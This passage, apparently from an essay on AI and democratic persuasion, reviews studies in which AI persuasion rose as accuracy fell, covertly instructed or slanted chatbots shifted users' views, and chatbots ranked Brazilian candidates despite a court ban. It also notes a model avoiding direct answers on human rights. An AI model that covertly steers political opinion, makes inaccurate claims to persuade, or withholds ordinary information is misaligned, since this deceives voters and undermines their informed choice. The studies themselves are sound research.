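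The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points, about twice the drop in their ratings of how well it understood them. Across all the human and AI conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. In the 2025 experiments, each additional claim was likewise associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

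The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' total by 54%, or about 1.6 claims per conversation, which implies that they still made fewer than five. The slowed-down AI made about twelve and did no better. The researchers varied the AI's speed and length directly, but they did not vary the number of claims on its own. They also don't know why claims persuade. Each one may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to contain the argument a particular listener cares about, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

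Still, if much of AI's persuasive effect comes from factual argument, it is hard to separate persuading people from informing them. Suppose the system answers the citizen's question about the network with 37 facts. It may have picked them because they favour a yes vote, which is campaigning, or because they matter most to her decision, which is good teaching even if they also favour yes. In either case she would probably say she had learned a lot, and the answer could change her vote. On Klenk's account of manipulation, the difference lies in why the system chose those facts, which she can't see.

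Neither set of experiments included a model that gave people equally dense information about both sides. So they can't show how much of the shift came from hearing only one side, and how much would have followed from a fair account of the evidence. Inspectors could count the system's claims for and against the network, but an equal count would be misleading if the evidence favoured one side.

### Why accuracy fell as persuasion rose

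Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the 2025 conversations. On a sample, its ratings were close to those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the share was lower in the conditions that persuaded people most. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This version was more persuasive than the older one but about 13 percentage points less accurate overall. In the most persuasive conditions, which moved people 15.9 points, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

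The evidence is against the idea that falsehoods persuade better than facts. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive after adjusting for the total number of claims. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The most likely explanation for the false claims is that models asked for a great many facts ran out of ones they could supply reliably.

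If that explanation is right, a better-informed model should be able to persuade people without the errors. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) provides some evidence that this is already possible. Its chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the 2025 average, and 95.7% of them were accurate. The study covers a single model, so it does not show that the trade-off has disappeared in general. But a superintelligence would presumably know plenty of true facts about an energy network, so requiring it to be accurate would do very little to limit its power to persuade.

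Voters would do little to enforce such a rule. In the 2026 contests, people's suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Errors may also be more common on one side than the other. The political scientists Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, whom Nature Asia (2025) quotes, warn that this can happen even when a model is explicitly told to be truthful, because it may have more information that supports one side.

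### Changing opinions and prompting action

The result of a vote depends on who turns out as well as on what people think. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did after talking to an AI. The researchers assigned 14,779 British adults to real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

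In the first of two experiments, a persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points, compared with a conversation on a neutral subject. In the second, which used strategies designed to prompt action, the increase was 19.7 points. People also became more likely to give money to the organisation behind the petition.

The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rose together perfectly. With so few cases, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. But the results for factual argument also suggest that the two effects are only weakly related. It was among the best strategies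 for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still increased signing by 16.2 points. The best strategy for getting signatures let the model combine several techniques, such as helping people plan when to act or building up from small commitments, and increased signing by 23.7 points.

Opinions also changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who already did. An inspector who looked only at opinion polls would therefore miss a system that swung the network ballot by getting one side's supporters to vote. However, no one in these experiments voted, and signing a petition takes less effort than going to a polling station.

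Facts can prompt action when they concern what the action will achieve. In the final part of the 2026 contests, an AI and professional canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 payment to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for it. The AI's main instruction was to explain what a donation would accomplish. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another £1, and neither the earlier conversations with the AI nor those with the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

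### Resistance to persuasion by AI

The people in these studies had agreed to take part and were paid. In ordinary life, voters might object to an AI that tried to win them over. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to imagine hearing from a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. The campaigner was either a human or a chatbot, and the aim was either to inform or to persuade.

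People saw outreach meant to persuade them as a greater threat to their freedom, by 0.87 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.79 in the United Kingdom, and found it less acceptable. Using a chatbot instead of a person lowered acceptability by more than half a point in both countries and lowered opinions of the organisation responsible by about as much. The combined effect of persuasion and a chatbot was no larger than the sum of their separate effects, and in the United Kingdom it was smaller on some measures.

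But people were just as willing to talk with the chatbot as with a human. Their disapproval might discourage a campaign from using AI, since the campaign has a reputation to lose, but it would not necessarily keep people from talking to the chatbot. Under popular command, citizens would also usually start the conversation themselves, to get information.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that a chatbot persuaded people less when they were told it intended to persuade them, even though its arguments were mostly accurate. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar effect when people believe that a model is politically biased. Both findings suggest that people would resist a system with a reputation for neutrality less than they resisted the models in these experiments. An honest system would also have no persuasive intent to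 disclose, so citizens would get no warning of any accidental influence.

### Long-term advice and competing voices

Nearly all of these participants talked to an unfamiliar AI for a few minutes about each issue. A citizen whose society commands a superintelligence might have consulted it since childhood about her health and work as well as politics. Her trust could make its advice far more influential, or long experience could teach her when to discount it. Hackenburg and colleagues recommend testing whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects. A separate experiment on covert persuasion lasted eight weeks, still far shorter than a lifetime of advice.

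The experiments also leave out most of the competition in a real campaign. Each person heard from one persuader at a time, with nobody to answer its claims. If both sides had equally capable AI advocates, their efforts might largely cancel out. Voters might also become better informed, as the theory of competing persuaders predicts. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access would still leave power with whoever supplied the advocates, because the supplier could decide which positions they argued for. A single system that supplies the arguments for both sides is in a similar position.

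### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

Nobody has tested a system far more capable than any human, so we can only extrapolate how persuasive it would be. One reason to expect it to be more persuasive than the systems tested is that AI has already outperformed the best human persuaders in the tests, so human ability is evidently not the limit. Larger models were also more persuasive than smaller ones when post-training was the same. Choosing among candidate replies could probably work better too, because the experiments used this method only on replies written to the same instructions. A superintelligence could choose between entire strategies, and it might find the one fact that would change a particular citizen's mind without having to list 37 facts.

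Hackenburg and colleagues noted in 2025 that influential theories of communication set firm psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded. Their own results are consistent with diminishing returns. In the 2026 contests, persuasiveness rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each equal gain required multiplying the number of claims by the same factor. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points. If that pattern held, another 4 points would take about 114 claims, and at the AI's usual length per claim, the citizen would have to read nearly 6,000 words.

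Few people would read that much about an energy network. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*. Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as a sign that the long, factual conversations that persuade best may be the hardest to get people to have outside a paid survey. This difficulty may well be the tightest limit on an ordinary campaign, but it is a much weaker limit on a system that people already rely on for most of their information.

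The average effect rose only modestly between the two sets of experiments, from 10.6 points for fact-based argument in 2025 to about 13 for the models in the 2026 contests. The comparison is rough, because the debaters had picked issues on which they expected people to be persuadable. It gives some support to the idea that a single conversation has a limited effect, but very little information about the effect of thousands of conversations. Even if no conversation could move people more than 15 points, a system that spoke to every voter would rarely need a shift that large to decide a close vote.

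## Experiments on covert and unintended influence

People usually ask an AI adviser for help with a task, such as explaining a bill or drafting a letter, and rarely ask it to change their minds. A political opinion may still come up in the process, and several experiments have measured how this affects people's views. In some, researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to favour one side, while in others they didn't assign it a side.

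### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's initial view. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

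Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

The covert chatbot may have had few chances to argue. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers some support for this, finding that even political conversations with chatbots are mostly practical. Information seeking, writing and document work made up 89.5% of what users asked for in them. A chatbot helping someone with a government form has little occasion to bring up economic policy.

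Users may also have paid little attention when the chatbot did argue. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* divides persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. A person reading an answer about her mortgage may skip a remark about tax, but in an open debate the argument is all there is to read. The remark would also have to be short, because users would notice dozens of facts about tax in an answer about a mortgage. That could make it less persuasive, since Hackenburg and colleagues traced AI's advantage over expert debaters to the amount of information it delivered quickly.

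Timing may also have contributed, because the open conversation came last and its effect had less time to fade than that of an argument from the second week. In the British experiments of 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that less than half the effect of an open conversation remained after a month.

The covert chatbot probably failed because the policy seldom came up. If so, the result is little reassurance about the energy network when citizens ask the system directly about a ballot, since they would be looking for an answer and would read it closely. The experiment is better evidence of how much the system could influence them through asides, such as mentioning power cuts in an answer about buying a freezer.

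Repetition can have a larger effect when people attend to every answer. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged 300 times whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and saw an AI's answer each time. They changed their judgement about a third of the time when the AI disagreed. Working with a biased AI also made people's own judgements more biased. People probably hold judgements of faces much less firmly than views on policy, but the result is a reason not to assume that small influences always fade before they can add up.

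The eight-week experiment also does not measure the influence of an ordinary assistant. Its comparison group used an unmodified chatbot, and any influence that chatbot had on opinion would have affected both groups, so the result reflects only the effect of adding a covert instruction. Because the instructed chatbot opposed each user's view, it pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions, whereas a system that favored one side would push all users the same way.

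Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not appeared in the real world. The small covert effect is consistent with that argument. But an accidental lean would be harder to notice because there would be no campaign behind it.

### Chatbots with a hidden lean

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested people who sought information from a chatbot and got a slant they had not asked for. The 299 participants were Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Each used a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 to learn about two obscure political topics. The researchers produced the slant by adding hidden text to each request, and they did not mention that any version was biased.

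Participants mostly used the chatbot as a search engine. About 81% of their opening questions asked what the topic was, and only about 6% of participants asked for the chatbot's opinion. Many still shifted towards its political leaning. Compared with members of their own party who used the neutral version, Democrats who used the conservative version became more favourable to topics that conservatives usually support, and Republicans who used the liberal version became less favourable to them.

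In a second task, participants acted as a mayor dividing a budget among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. They showed the chatbot their plan, and 48% asked what it thought. Democrats who used the conservative version took an average of 5.7% of the budget away from education, while Republicans who used the liberal version took 6.6% away from public safety. Fisher and colleagues measured all this straight after the conversations, so the experiment does not show whether the changes lasted.

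The neutral version also changed opinions, even though it had declined to take a stance on 76% of the questions in a political test. On topics that liberals usually support, it moved members of both parties in a liberal direction, and the liberal version moved them no further. Fisher and colleagues suggest that people have no settled position on obscure topics, so their view depends on which aspect is most prominent. A plain description of multifamily housing, one of the topics, may have made it sound attractive.

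### Models that nobody told to persuade

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) studied models with whatever political lean their training had given them. They recruited 935 registered American voters while Joe Biden was still expected to be the Democratic candidate for president. Of these voters, 695 discussed Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with one of three models over five exchanges. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone.

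Biden's lead in the sample grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points. Nearly 20% of Trump's initial supporters became less favourable to him, and 24% of neutral participants moved to Biden, while Biden's supporters did not change significantly. Each switch from Trump to Biden changes the lead by two votes, so about two people in every hundred switching would have the same effect.

Potter and colleagues could not tell which features of the conversations moved people. Neutral voters shifted more when the model's answers favoured Biden more, but that is only a correlation. They also warn that such effects usually fade and may be weaker closer to an election.

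Later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a model must try to persuade people to change their views. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that conversations moved people 3.5 points towards the model's own position, with the conditions pooled. Models told to argue a side had a large effect, but those that only gave information had no detectable effect. The estimate for the latter was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

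*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found the opposite in spoken conversations. Participants rated their opinion on a scale from −5 ("not far enough") to 5 ("too far"). Compared with a control group, a model that argued for "too far" moved people 0.38 points in that direction, and a model that argued for "not far enough" moved them 0.96 points in the other. A model with no instruction to take a side moved people 0.37 points toward "not far enough", about as large an effect as that of the model arguing for "too far".

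A balanced chatbot can also leave people with a different opinion. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 31% of participants who used a balanced chatbot changed their opinion, compared with 59% of those whose chatbot opposed them. The study had only 83 participants. It also had no group without a chatbot, so some of the 31% might have changed their minds anyway.

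Because these results conflict, it isn't safe to assume that an uninstructed model has a typical effect, or that it has none. The effect probably depends partly on whether the facts favour one side. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested this with conspiracy theories, where they usually do. An AI that provided relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, reduced belief by 11.6 points on average. This reduction was not detectably smaller than the one produced by an AI that was trying to persuade. An AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument was much less effective.

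This is good news when the public holds a mistaken factual belief, such as that the network will halve bills within a year, because the system could correct the mistake without campaigning. But an inspector who saw a large change in opinion could not infer that the system had tried to cause it, since the change might be what good information should produce.

### Slanted help with writing

Suppose a citizen is writing to her local newspaper about the network. She types "The new pylons will" and the system offers "keep our hospitals running through the winter". She had meant to write about the forest, but she accepts the suggestion because it is true and saves her some effort. She didn't ask for advice, but her letter now contains a reason to vote yes that the system supplied.

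In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society, some of them with a language model assistant that favoured one answer. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) also found, in two experiments with 2,582 people in total, that participants' later attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. Most participants did not realise that its suggestions were biased.

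The suggestions changed attitudes more than the same sort of argument supplied as finished text, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The researchers attribute this to people partly persuading themselves when they write a view down. This may be why a slanted assistant can change attitudes when asides in a chatbot's answers mostly did not. A writer has to read a suggestion to decide whether to use it, and if she uses it, she has taken a public position. However, the surveys measured attitudes just after the writing task, so these results do not establish how long the change lasts.

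Writing is also a large part of how people use AI in politics. An inspector who examined only the system's answers to questions about the ballot would miss the letters, speeches and complaints it helped citizens write.

### When the aim is to inform

A good source of political information is meant to change what people believe. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, compared chatbots with internet search as sources of this kind. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes their trials, which involved 2,858 people in total. Participants rated true and false statements about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and COVID-19, researched two of these subjects, and then rated the statements again.

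Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell by almost the same amount whether people used a chatbot or a search engine. Chatbot users also finished sooner. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey likewise found that people learned about crime rates and vaccine safety roughly as well from ChatGPT as from Google, and better than with no help.

The British participants' political views moved as well. After researching a subject, they agreed more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones. The shift was the same size with chatbots as with search, so it evidently did not require conversation with an AI. The facts may have favoured progressive positions on these subjects. Chatbots and search results may also share a slant, since both draw heavily on the same published material. Comparing chatbots with search cannot distinguish these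 explanations.

Luettgau and colleagues also told a chatbot to argue for a randomly chosen side, or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither version changed people's beliefs more than the ordinary chatbot did. Open persuasion has had large effects, but these participants had come to check facts rather than to argue. Like the users of the covert chatbot, they may have given the model little opportunity to persuade them. Luettgau and colleagues tested short sessions with models that are now old, and they caution that more strongly biased models might have larger effects.

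The experiment closest to popular command used real ballot measures. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave 1,463 California voters either the state's official voter guide or a chatbot that answered only from that guide. The voters were about to decide on a higher minimum wage, local rent control and tougher penalties for some crimes. On questions that required reading far into the guide, the chatbot raised the share of correct answers by 13.7 percentage points, cutting the error rate from about 24% to 11%. Chatbot users were also about half as likely to be very confident of a wrong answer.

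A week later, without the chatbot or the guide to consult, the two groups knew the same amount. The chatbot therefore seems to have helped people find answers more than remember them. Citizens who relied on such a system would need to consult it again before each vote, and each consultation would be a new chance to influence them.

Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted. But only 913 participants answered the survey after election day. If half of them had used the chatbot and all had voted, the margin of error for a difference in the yes vote would have been about 6.5 points. The experiment could easily have missed a shift of two or three points, so it is weak evidence that confining a chatbot to an official guide makes its effect neutral.

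### Noticing a lean and resisting it

Knowing about the bias did little to protect people from it in several of these experiments. Fisher and colleagues found that participants who recognised a chatbot's bias were swayed about as much as those who did not. People who said they knew more about AI were swayed slightly less. Both findings are correlations, because the researchers did not choose who would notice the bias or know about AI. Digital Watch reports that researchers tested the effect of awareness more directly for the biased writing suggestions, by warning people of the bias either before or after they wrote. Neither warning prevented the change in attitudes.

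*Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read policy messages that moved their views by almost 10 points. Labeling the messages as AI-written did not change this effect, although most participants believed the label. Such a label identifies who wrote a message but gives readers little reason to think the message is wrong.

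Other warnings have worked better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a small amount of teaching gave some protection, and in earlier experiments people resisted a chatbot more once they knew it was meant to persuade them. These warnings may have worked better because they gave people a reason to examine the argument. Developers could give a similar warning about an accidental lean only after finding it, and they could then try to correct it.

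Citizens might also protect themselves by arguing back, but people seem to do this less with an AI. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which a language model wrote every reply, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and were more persuaded. They saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. The system could invite objections and answer them seriously, though nobody has shown that this would make people resist it as much as they resist one another.

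Most users may see no reason to resist a chatbot's political influence. In a survey just after Britain's 2024 election, Luettgau and colleagues found that 62% of people who had used chatbots for political information considered them politically neutral.

### What one point is worth

If 30 million people vote on extending the energy network, a shift of 1 percentage point towards yes moves 300,000 votes from no to yes and changes the gap between the two sides by 600,000. An extension that would have lost with 49.4% of the vote would pass with 50.4%. A shift of that size would not have changed the result for the original network, which won 54%.

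The one-point shift in the covert experiment might be smaller in a national vote. The experiment's chatbot argued against each participant's existing view, but a system that leaned towards yes could win new votes only from people who would otherwise vote no. If they were half the electorate and one in a hundred of them switched, yes would gain half a percentage point, or 150,000 votes. That would still turn a 49.6% yes vote into a majority.

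Such a lean matters more when everyone has the same adviser. If 100 advisers each serve an equal share of the voters, and each independently shifts its users by one point in a random direction, most of the shifts cancel. The typical national shift is one point divided by the square root of 100, which is a tenth of a point, or 30,000 votes. If one adviser serves everybody, the national shift is the full point, or 300,000 votes, even though no citizen is influenced more than before.

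Using many AI advisers limits their combined influence on public opinion only if their political leanings are independent. When Potter and colleagues had 18 models vote repeatedly in a simulated presidential election, 16 chose Biden every time. A hundred advisers with a shared leaning like this would shift public opinion almost as much as a single adviser would.

A shift of this size is also hard to detect. A simple experiment would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of finding a one-percentage-point difference in a close yes-or-no vote. Asking people's opinions beforehand would reduce that number, but one group would still have to go without the system's advice.

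## Neutrality rules tested on the chatbots that voters consult

Millions of people already ask chatbots about politics. After Britain's 2024 election, Luettgau and colleagues estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used one to find information relevant to their vote. *Don't ask AI for election advice* (de León, Votta and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,220 Dutch citizens before the October 2025 general election. One in ten said they were likely to ask an AI tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues, and another 13% said they might. Among people aged 18 to 34, 17% said they were likely to ask, compared with 6% of those aged 55 or over.

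The survey implies that about 1.8 million people nationwide might ask. De León and colleagues suspect that the true number is higher, because people play down habits they expect others to disapprove of. It could also be lower, since people don't always do what they say they are likely to do. Dutch voters often turn to online voting guides only a few days before an election, so many would probably ask a chatbot that late too, leaving little time for anyone to correct a bad answer.

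Most political requests to chatbots are practical, but some people ask whom to vote for. The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) reports that Brazilian users of the social network X listed their criteria and asked its chatbot, Grok, which presidential candidate to choose. One candidate, Flávio Bolsonaro, had urged his followers to "ask Chat what the truth is".

### Neutral aims and neutral effects

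Neutrality of aim means not trying to favour any side, and neutrality of effect means not helping any side more than another. A chatbot can have either without the other. One that nobody designed to take sides may still steer most of its users to the same party, while a partisan chatbot that persuades nobody has no effect on the vote.

The political philosopher John Rawls distinguished between neutrality of aim and neutrality of effect in governments. A state is neutral in aim if it does nothing "intended to favor or promote" one general view of right and wrong over another (quoted in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025). Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible, and that it was futile to try to counteract a state's effects on what people come to believe. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) gives the example of schools, which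 make some ways of life more attractive than others whatever they teach. The philosopher Joseph Raz similarly argued that no serious political morality can be neutral between the ideals that people will adopt in future, because it improves the prospects of some and harms those of others.

Rawls and Raz were writing about whole societies, and a chatbot's single answer about pylons influences people much less than a school system does. But a superintelligence that taught children about energy and advised them for the rest of their lives would influence them at least as much as their schools do.

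Neutrality of effect also conflicts with informing people. Suppose 55% of citizens support the energy network because they expect it to halve their bills, but only 45% would support it if they knew that bills will rise for eight years. Correcting the mistake would lower support by ten points. To leave the result unchanged, the system would have to either let the mistake stand or select other true facts in order to win back the ten points. Klenk would call the second option manipulation, even though the system was only trying to avoid affecting the vote.

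Fisher and colleagues add several reasons why even a careful adviser cannot be completely neutral. Silence helps whichever side is already stronger. Moderation is itself a political position, and so is the belief in tolerance that makes neutrality seem desirable. Neutrality is also hard to verify, since nobody can observe an adviser's intentions directly or be sure of its effects. Fisher and colleagues nevertheless adopt Raz's view that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and ask how closely an AI system can approximate it.

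### Eight approximations and their costs

Fisher and colleagues describe eight techniques. Four apply to a single answer, three to everything one AI system says, and the last to all the AI systems that people use. The table applies them to a citizen's question about how to vote on the network.

| Technique | What the citizen gets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | She learns nothing, and refusing only one side's questions would be a bias |
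| Avoidance | A related fact, such as the date of the ballot | It may frustrate her, and stating a fact can look like endorsing it |
| Reasonable pluralism | Every reasonable view of the network | Someone must decide what is reasonable, and weak views may look as strong as good ones |
| Output transparency | A one-sided answer, labelled as such | The answer can still influence her |
| Uniform neutrality | The same answer as her neighbour | It ignores her circumstances |
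| Reflective neutrality | An answer that shares her own leaning | It may entrench what she already thinks |
| System transparency | A public account of the adviser's leanings | Knowing about a bias doesn't remove its influence |
| Neutrality through diversity | A choice of advisers with different leanings | It requires real variety, and contradictory answers may confuse her |

A developer cannot combine all eight. Uniform neutrality would forbid the system from tailoring its answers by mentioning power cuts to the citizen and the forest to her neighbour. Reflective neutrality would encourage it to go further and agree with each of them. Diversity is impossible if everyone consults the same superintelligence. The system could imitate several advisers with different views, but it would then choose which views to include.

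Refusal is the easiest technique to check, but it is probably the worst when the public gives the orders, because citizens need information to give sensible ones. In *Inteligencia artificial y elecciones*, Curvale (2026) studies Ecuador's 2025 presidential run-off and asks whether a chatbot's caution is a democratic virtue or a limit on people's right to information. Avoidance can mislead people more subtly. If someone asks what share of a budget should go to schools and the chatbot replies that the current share is 30%, they may take that figure as a recommendation.

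Fisher and colleagues also examined which techniques language models were already using. They turned 150 political questions into 3,000 prompts and gave them to several models from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o presented a range of reasonable views in 99.3% of its answers. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side without acknowledging it in about 21% of its answers, and Meta's Llama 3.3 did so in about 8%.

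The researchers wanted direct answers about the rights listed in the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead presented several views 69% of the time and avoided the question 17% of the time. Whether this was too cautious depends on whether one considers those rights open to debate. GPT-4o labelled all the answers, including its own. Humans checked a small sample and agreed with only 75% of the labels, so small differences between the models mean little.

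### Two parties in more than half the answers

Shortly before the Dutch election, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), compared four popular chatbots with StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established online guides that show voters which parties best match their views. The AP's *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in over 56% of cases, and that one chatbot did so in over 80%.

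Those parties were the far-right PVV and the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts their shares at 30% and 25%. Because those shares are fairly close, the chatbots might have passed a test that checked only whether they favoured the right or the left. They mostly disadvantaged the other parties. Four of these, including the Christian Democrats, almost never came first, even when a user's views matched theirs exactly.

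The result therefore fails even the most permissive standard in the table. Reflective neutrality allows a chatbot to agree with its users, but a chatbot that met this standard would have directed a Christian Democrat to the Christian Democrats. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens attributed the failures to unverifiable training data and to wrong or outdated information from the internet, and did not accuse any company of wanting these parties to win.

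The effect on the election is unknown. The centrist party D66 won the most votes although the chatbots seldom put it first, so their advice evidently did not decide who came top. It could still have affected the results of other parties. A Dutch parliamentary seat requires about 70,000 votes. If 1.8 million people had asked a chatbot and 4% of them had changed their vote because of the answer, that would have been 72,000 votes.

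The voting guides are a useful comparison because their makers publish how they interpret each party's position, so a party or a voter can dispute a match. The guides are still not neutral in effect, because their makers choose which policies to ask about. A guide with several questions on farming will produce different matches from one with several on housing. The AP asked chatbot companies to stop people from using their products for voting advice, and said that any AI system offering it should meet the European Union's strict legal requirements for high-risk AI.

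### Brazil's ban on recommendations

In March 2026, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court adopted a resolution that forbids chatbots to rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates, or to give opinions that favour or disfavour them. The ban applies even if the user asks, according to Bahia Notícias' *Chatbots de IA ignoram normas do TSE e tentam influenciar eleitores* (2026).

*Boca de IA* (2026), a series of tests by the Rio de Janeiro technology institute ITS Rio, describes the resolution as also covering indirect influence on a voter's choice. Read literally, that would require chatbots to be neutral in their effect on votes, so one that accurately described a candidate's tax plan would break the rule whenever the description won or lost the candidate a vote. Researchers who tested compliance mostly looked for rankings and recommendations, which are much easier to recognise than indirect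 influence.

Weeks after the court adopted the rule, journalists at the news agency AFP asked ChatGPT, Grok and Google's Gemini who the "best candidates for the 2026 elections" would be. All three ranked politicians, according to The Star. ChatGPT's top picks were two right-wing politicians: the governor of São Paulo, who had already ruled out running, and a former governor of Minas Gerais. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva came between second and fifth. Flávio Bolsonaro, his main rival in the polls, came last or did not appear.

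In April, a Brazilian observatory on AI in elections gave five chatbots the same 14 prompts. Most of the chatbots produced rankings when asked who was best on the economy, public security or education, often on vague criteria. Meta AI sometimes avoided a direct ranking but changed the order of the names in later answers. Carla Rodrigues, who coordinates the observatory, told Bahia Notícias that the main danger was "false neutrality", in which users mistake an opaque political judgement for objective analysis.

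The campaign group Ekō tested whether chatbots' answers depended on the voter. Between 24 June and 1 July, its researchers posed as three voters with different politics and asked four chatbots the same 25 questions. Diário da Região's *Alucinação eleitoral* (2026) reports that most recommendations matched the voter's profile. Grok suggested Flávio Bolsonaro to the conservative, adding that a vote for Lula made no sense for someone with that profile, and suggested Lula to the progressive. *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (Lopes, 2026) reports that the newspaper Correio Braziliense ran its own test and found differences between the platforms.

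Grok's answers were an example of reflective neutrality, which Fisher and colleagues count as a way of approximating neutrality and the Brazilian court prohibits. Both positions have some merit. If equal numbers of conservatives and progressives ask, agreeing with all of them gives neither candidate an obvious advantage. But each voter is told that the other candidate is not worth considering, and a voter who described himself carelessly could receive a confident recommendation based on a mistake.

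By August, chatbots were still ranking politicians. They did so in 90% of cases in ITS Rio's fourth round of tests, which covered the presidency and the governorships of all 26 states and the Federal District, according to Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026).

The electoral court's own disinformation unit was much more positive, telling prosecutors on 2 September that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when people asked them to recommend candidates. The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026) presents this assessment as generous in light of a new study of eight chatbots. The chatbots got most facts about the election right, but certain prompts could still lead them to pick a candidate. *Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor* (Panho, 2026) also reports that AI tools suggested candidates,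 based on an analysis of 18,360 answers from 1,679 conversations. The two articles probably describe the same study, so they should not count as separate evidence.

Both verdicts could be correct. A chatbot may refuse to tell a voter whom to vote for, but answer when she asks who has the best economic plan or describes herself and asks for the closest match. In that case, an inspector who used only direct questions would report good behaviour and miss the frequent violations that dozens of other wordings would reveal. Companies may also have improved their products between August and September.

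The resolution set no specific penalties. Diogo Rais, an electoral lawyer, told AFP that the court could impose daily fines, but companies could challenge the amounts. Nascimento (2026), in *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026*, argues that Brazil had the rule it needed but lacked public tests of whether chatbots obeyed it. If the court, the companies and outside researchers had agreed on a set of test prompts beforehand, they would have had less to dispute in September, although companies could have trained their chatbots to pass that set.

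### Who comes first in the list

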